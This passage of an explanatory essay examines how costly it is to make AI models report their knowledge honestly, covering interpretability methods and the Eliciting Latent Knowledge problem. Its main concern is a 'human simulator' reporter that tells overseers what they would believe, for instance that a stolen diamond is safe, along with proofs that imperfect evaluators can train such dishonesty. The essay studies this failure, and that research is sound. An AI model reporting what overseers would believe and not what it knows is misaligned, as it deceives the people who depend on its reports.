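Real prose would take longer to read, because much of it tells readers things they already know. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. At that density, and with the paper's lower capacity figure of 2 bits per weight, the account of the larger model would run to at least 4.7 trillion words and take over 37,000 years to read.

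These figures are rough. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as the model in the table. Many facts also appear too rarely in real training data for models to store them efficiently. In the experiments behind the 2-bit figure, each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight when each appeared only 100 times. Much of what the weights contain isn't facts. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise it until they reach capacity, then begin to learn general patterns instead.

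The estimates could also be too low. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on up to 49,920 random facts to find the narrowest network that could memorise them all. Earlier experiments had found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, but here each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts a network could hold. The researchers think earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. However, their network sizes exclude the table that represents each name as a list of numbers, and that table grew with the number of facts.

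Even so, a weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, so the report for a model with such weights couldn't be longer than about four and a half times the length estimated in the table.

A developer could produce a complete report in minutes by handing over the weights, but this would be as unhelpful as printing the chess program's code. In Kirsh's terms, it would leave nearly all of the computation to the reader. Useful reports have to answer particular questions, so someone has to know what to ask.

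### What it costs to answer a question

Answering particular questions brings the price down, but it doesn't remove it. The table gives an example of each kind of cost.

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B needed descriptions of 1,024 features per layer to reach 71% of its final score at describing features. |
| Computation for each answer | Models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but only by writing extra text first. |
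| Detail lost in words | Descriptions of three Claude models' activations left 20–40% of the variance unexplained. |
| Performance | GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power when it had to use a readable version of its activations. |
| Checking | Researchers used 500 new photographs to narrow 14 proposed differences between men's and women's eyes down to five. |

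A developer can often trade one of these costs for another. Training a model to report something is a large one-time expense, while letting it think adds a small cost to every answer, so training makes more sense for questions people will ask millions of times. Skipping the checks also saves money, but then nobody knows whether the training or thinking has made the reports accurate.

The GPT-4 result comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that people can understand each feature. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with versions rebuilt from the features, GPT-4 got much worse at predicting text. Developers can study the features without running GPT-4 this way, but the drop in performance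 shows that the features leave out a good deal of what GPT-4 was using.

In 2025, Gao and other OpenAI researchers tried a more direct approach by training transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They looked for the parts of the network that carried out simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the matching quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well, and people could follow how some of them worked.

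The readable networks took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. A developer can't avoid this extra computation by using the readable network only for inspection, because it is also the network that performs the task. The models were also tiny by current standards. Even with a readable network, someone still has to find the relevant part and describe it to produce a report.

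### Is honest reporting nearly free?

Someone could accept these figures and still expect reporting to take less effort as systems improve. On this view, a system that predicts the world well must already have worked out much of what people want to know. If it can also use a human language, it only has to learn to connect its statements to what it has worked out. That should be little to learn compared with everything else the system has learned, so honest reporting should take almost no extra training.

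In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, find a similar idea plausible at first sight. They suggest that a system may most naturally answer questions by translating its understanding directly into human language. Much of their report is about how this could fail.

The argument holds fairly well for stored facts. In Calderon and colleagues' test, the leading models could recall most of the facts they had stored, and nearly nine in ten if they thought first. Thinking added only a little text to each answer, and nobody had to train a special reporter for each fact. The remaining failures show that models can't always recall a stored fact, but they don't show that reporting takes a lot of training or computation in general.

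The argument is much weaker for procedures, because a good model of the world doesn't have to include a model of itself. If Claude 3.5 Haiku contains no description of how it adds, a link has nothing to connect to. Someone has to produce the description, perhaps by tracing the calculation, and training the model to give it means repeating this work for many examples. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a model needed more data for every extra neuron it learned to report on.

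Preferences fall somewhere in between, since GPT-4o could report its random ones with moderate accuracy before anyone trained it to do so.

Each fact stored in a model is easy to state, but there are too many to list. Li points out that nobody can work out the year a particular contest began from general knowledge, so a model has to store it. Skills such as reasoning, however, can fit into fewer weights as training methods improve. Consistent with this, Li found no clear sign that newer open models recall a larger number of obscure facts than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved greatly at reasoning. There may therefore be far fewer procedures than facts to describe, and the hard part is finding out what those procedures are.

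Some procedures may also have no short description, as Marr suspected of protein folding. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might predict how a protein folds without explaining why. They think it very plausible that a model able to give the explanation would cost significantly more to train. If so, the explanation would be the main expense.

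### Two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. The system chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The researchers are most concerned with whether the diamond is still there, a question about neither a stored fact nor a procedure.

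To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that someone will tamper with the camera. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

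This training could produce two very different reporters. The "direct translator" extracts the predictor's conclusion about the diamond and puts it into words. The "human simulator" infers what a person who watched the footage would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The camera shows a thief taking it | "No" | "No" |
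| A thief takes it and leaves a convincing picture | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of case, because people can't give reliable answers for the third. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores, and developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it reproduces them.

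When two reporters score equally well, training may settle on the simpler one. Which one is simpler may depend on the predictor. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But a more powerful predictor may represent the world in terms further removed from ours. The number of people in a room, for example, is easy to work out from a predictor that tracks solid objects, harder from one that tracks molecules, and harder still from one that tracks fields. The translator may therefore have to grow with the predictor, while the size of the simulator depends only on how people think.

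Training may also push language models toward simulation, because most of it consists of learning what people would write. Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the one is what a human simulator would say.

### A cheap translator can still lose

If translation could become complicated without limit, honest reporting might be hopeless. Responding to this worry in an online discussion of the report, Paul Christiano agreed that the translator could become more complex without limit as predictors do, but doubted that this was true of its complexity relative to the predictor. For instance, the translator might always be 0.1% as complex as the predictor.

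Christiano would say that a predictor knows whether the diamond is there only if it behaves differently depending on the answer, and does so because this improves its predictions. A predictor that knows the answer must therefore have already found it. For this reason, he hoped that the translator would need to be no more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on human concepts.

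This is a reasonable hope, and it would keep translation affordable. But it doesn't ensure that training will produce a translator. Suppose that a translator needs 0.1% as many weights as the predictor, and that simulating a person's judgment takes 100 million weights. (Both numbers are purely illustrative.)

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion weights | 10 million | 100 million |
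| 1 trillion weights | 1 billion | 100 million |

In the second row, the translator adds only a thousandth to the size of the system, so honest reporting is "nearly free" in the sense the argument intended. But the simulator is ten times smaller than the translator, so training that favours simplicity would select the simulator. The argument compares the translator's size with that of the whole system, but training selects between the translator and other ways to get the same score.

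Developers could try to change this comparison by penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues see some promise in this, because a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. The penalty would help only if the training questions were hard enough that the simulator needed a lot of computation. Even very hard questions may not help, because neither reporter can find an answer that depends on breaking a code the predictor can't break.

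They also considered rewarding reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so this should favour the translator. But a skilled thief might first fix the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then decide whether to steal it. The predictor can then compute what a person will believe before it computes whether the diamond is still there, so the simulator can answer from an earlier stage than the translator.

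In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One proposal imagines a thief who puts a false picture in front of the camera faster in each attempt, until the change happens between two frames. The translator gives much the same answer each time, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. The center answered that activations needn't change smoothly with the world. If a predictor described the world in sentences, adding the word "not" would be a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning, and an honest translator's answer would jump too.

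These counterexamples show only that each proposal could fail in some plausible case. The center rejected proposals on that basis because it wanted a method that would work regardless of the predictor's internal workings. That standard is sensible for a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on this kind of training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In their setup, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. The system is fully capable, meaning that it earns as much reward as possible in every situation covered by training.

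Rewarding correct answers has some merit in this setting. Friedl and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. The difficulty comes from the evaluator's limits, and they prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be dishonest. It will say what the evaluator would believe.
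- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that says what the evaluator would believe. This holds for any training method that has no preference between fully capable systems.

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and gets every label right. A system that learned to recognise faulty code and one that learned to predict the engineer's labels would behave identically except on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people would most want help.

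The first result is more worrying in practice because people who label data make predictable mistakes. But it applies to a system that gets the best possible reward, and real models fall short of that. A model that hasn't learned all of its evaluator's mistakes might still answer honestly in some cases where the evaluator is wrong.

The second result shows only that training *may* go wrong, without giving a probability. It assumes that the training method does not favor any system over others that perform equally well, but real training finds some solutions more easily than others. The theorem therefore leaves open whether honest reporting is the easier solution to find, which was the question in the comparison between the two reporters.

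It also allows feedback that depends on more than a system's answers. Tang and colleagues gave such feedback on a small scale when they set a neuron to random values and trained the model to report them. Doing this for a belief about a diamond would be harder, because the developers would first have to find where the model represents that belief.

Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. Different concepts sometimes cause little trouble. For example, if a predictor records what is at every point in space, a translator can find the diamond by checking each point. Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases where a network's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and may have no short explanation. It isn't clear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's model corresponded to what people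 asked about. People might have to learn some of the system's concepts, as the grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's, before they could ask a better question.
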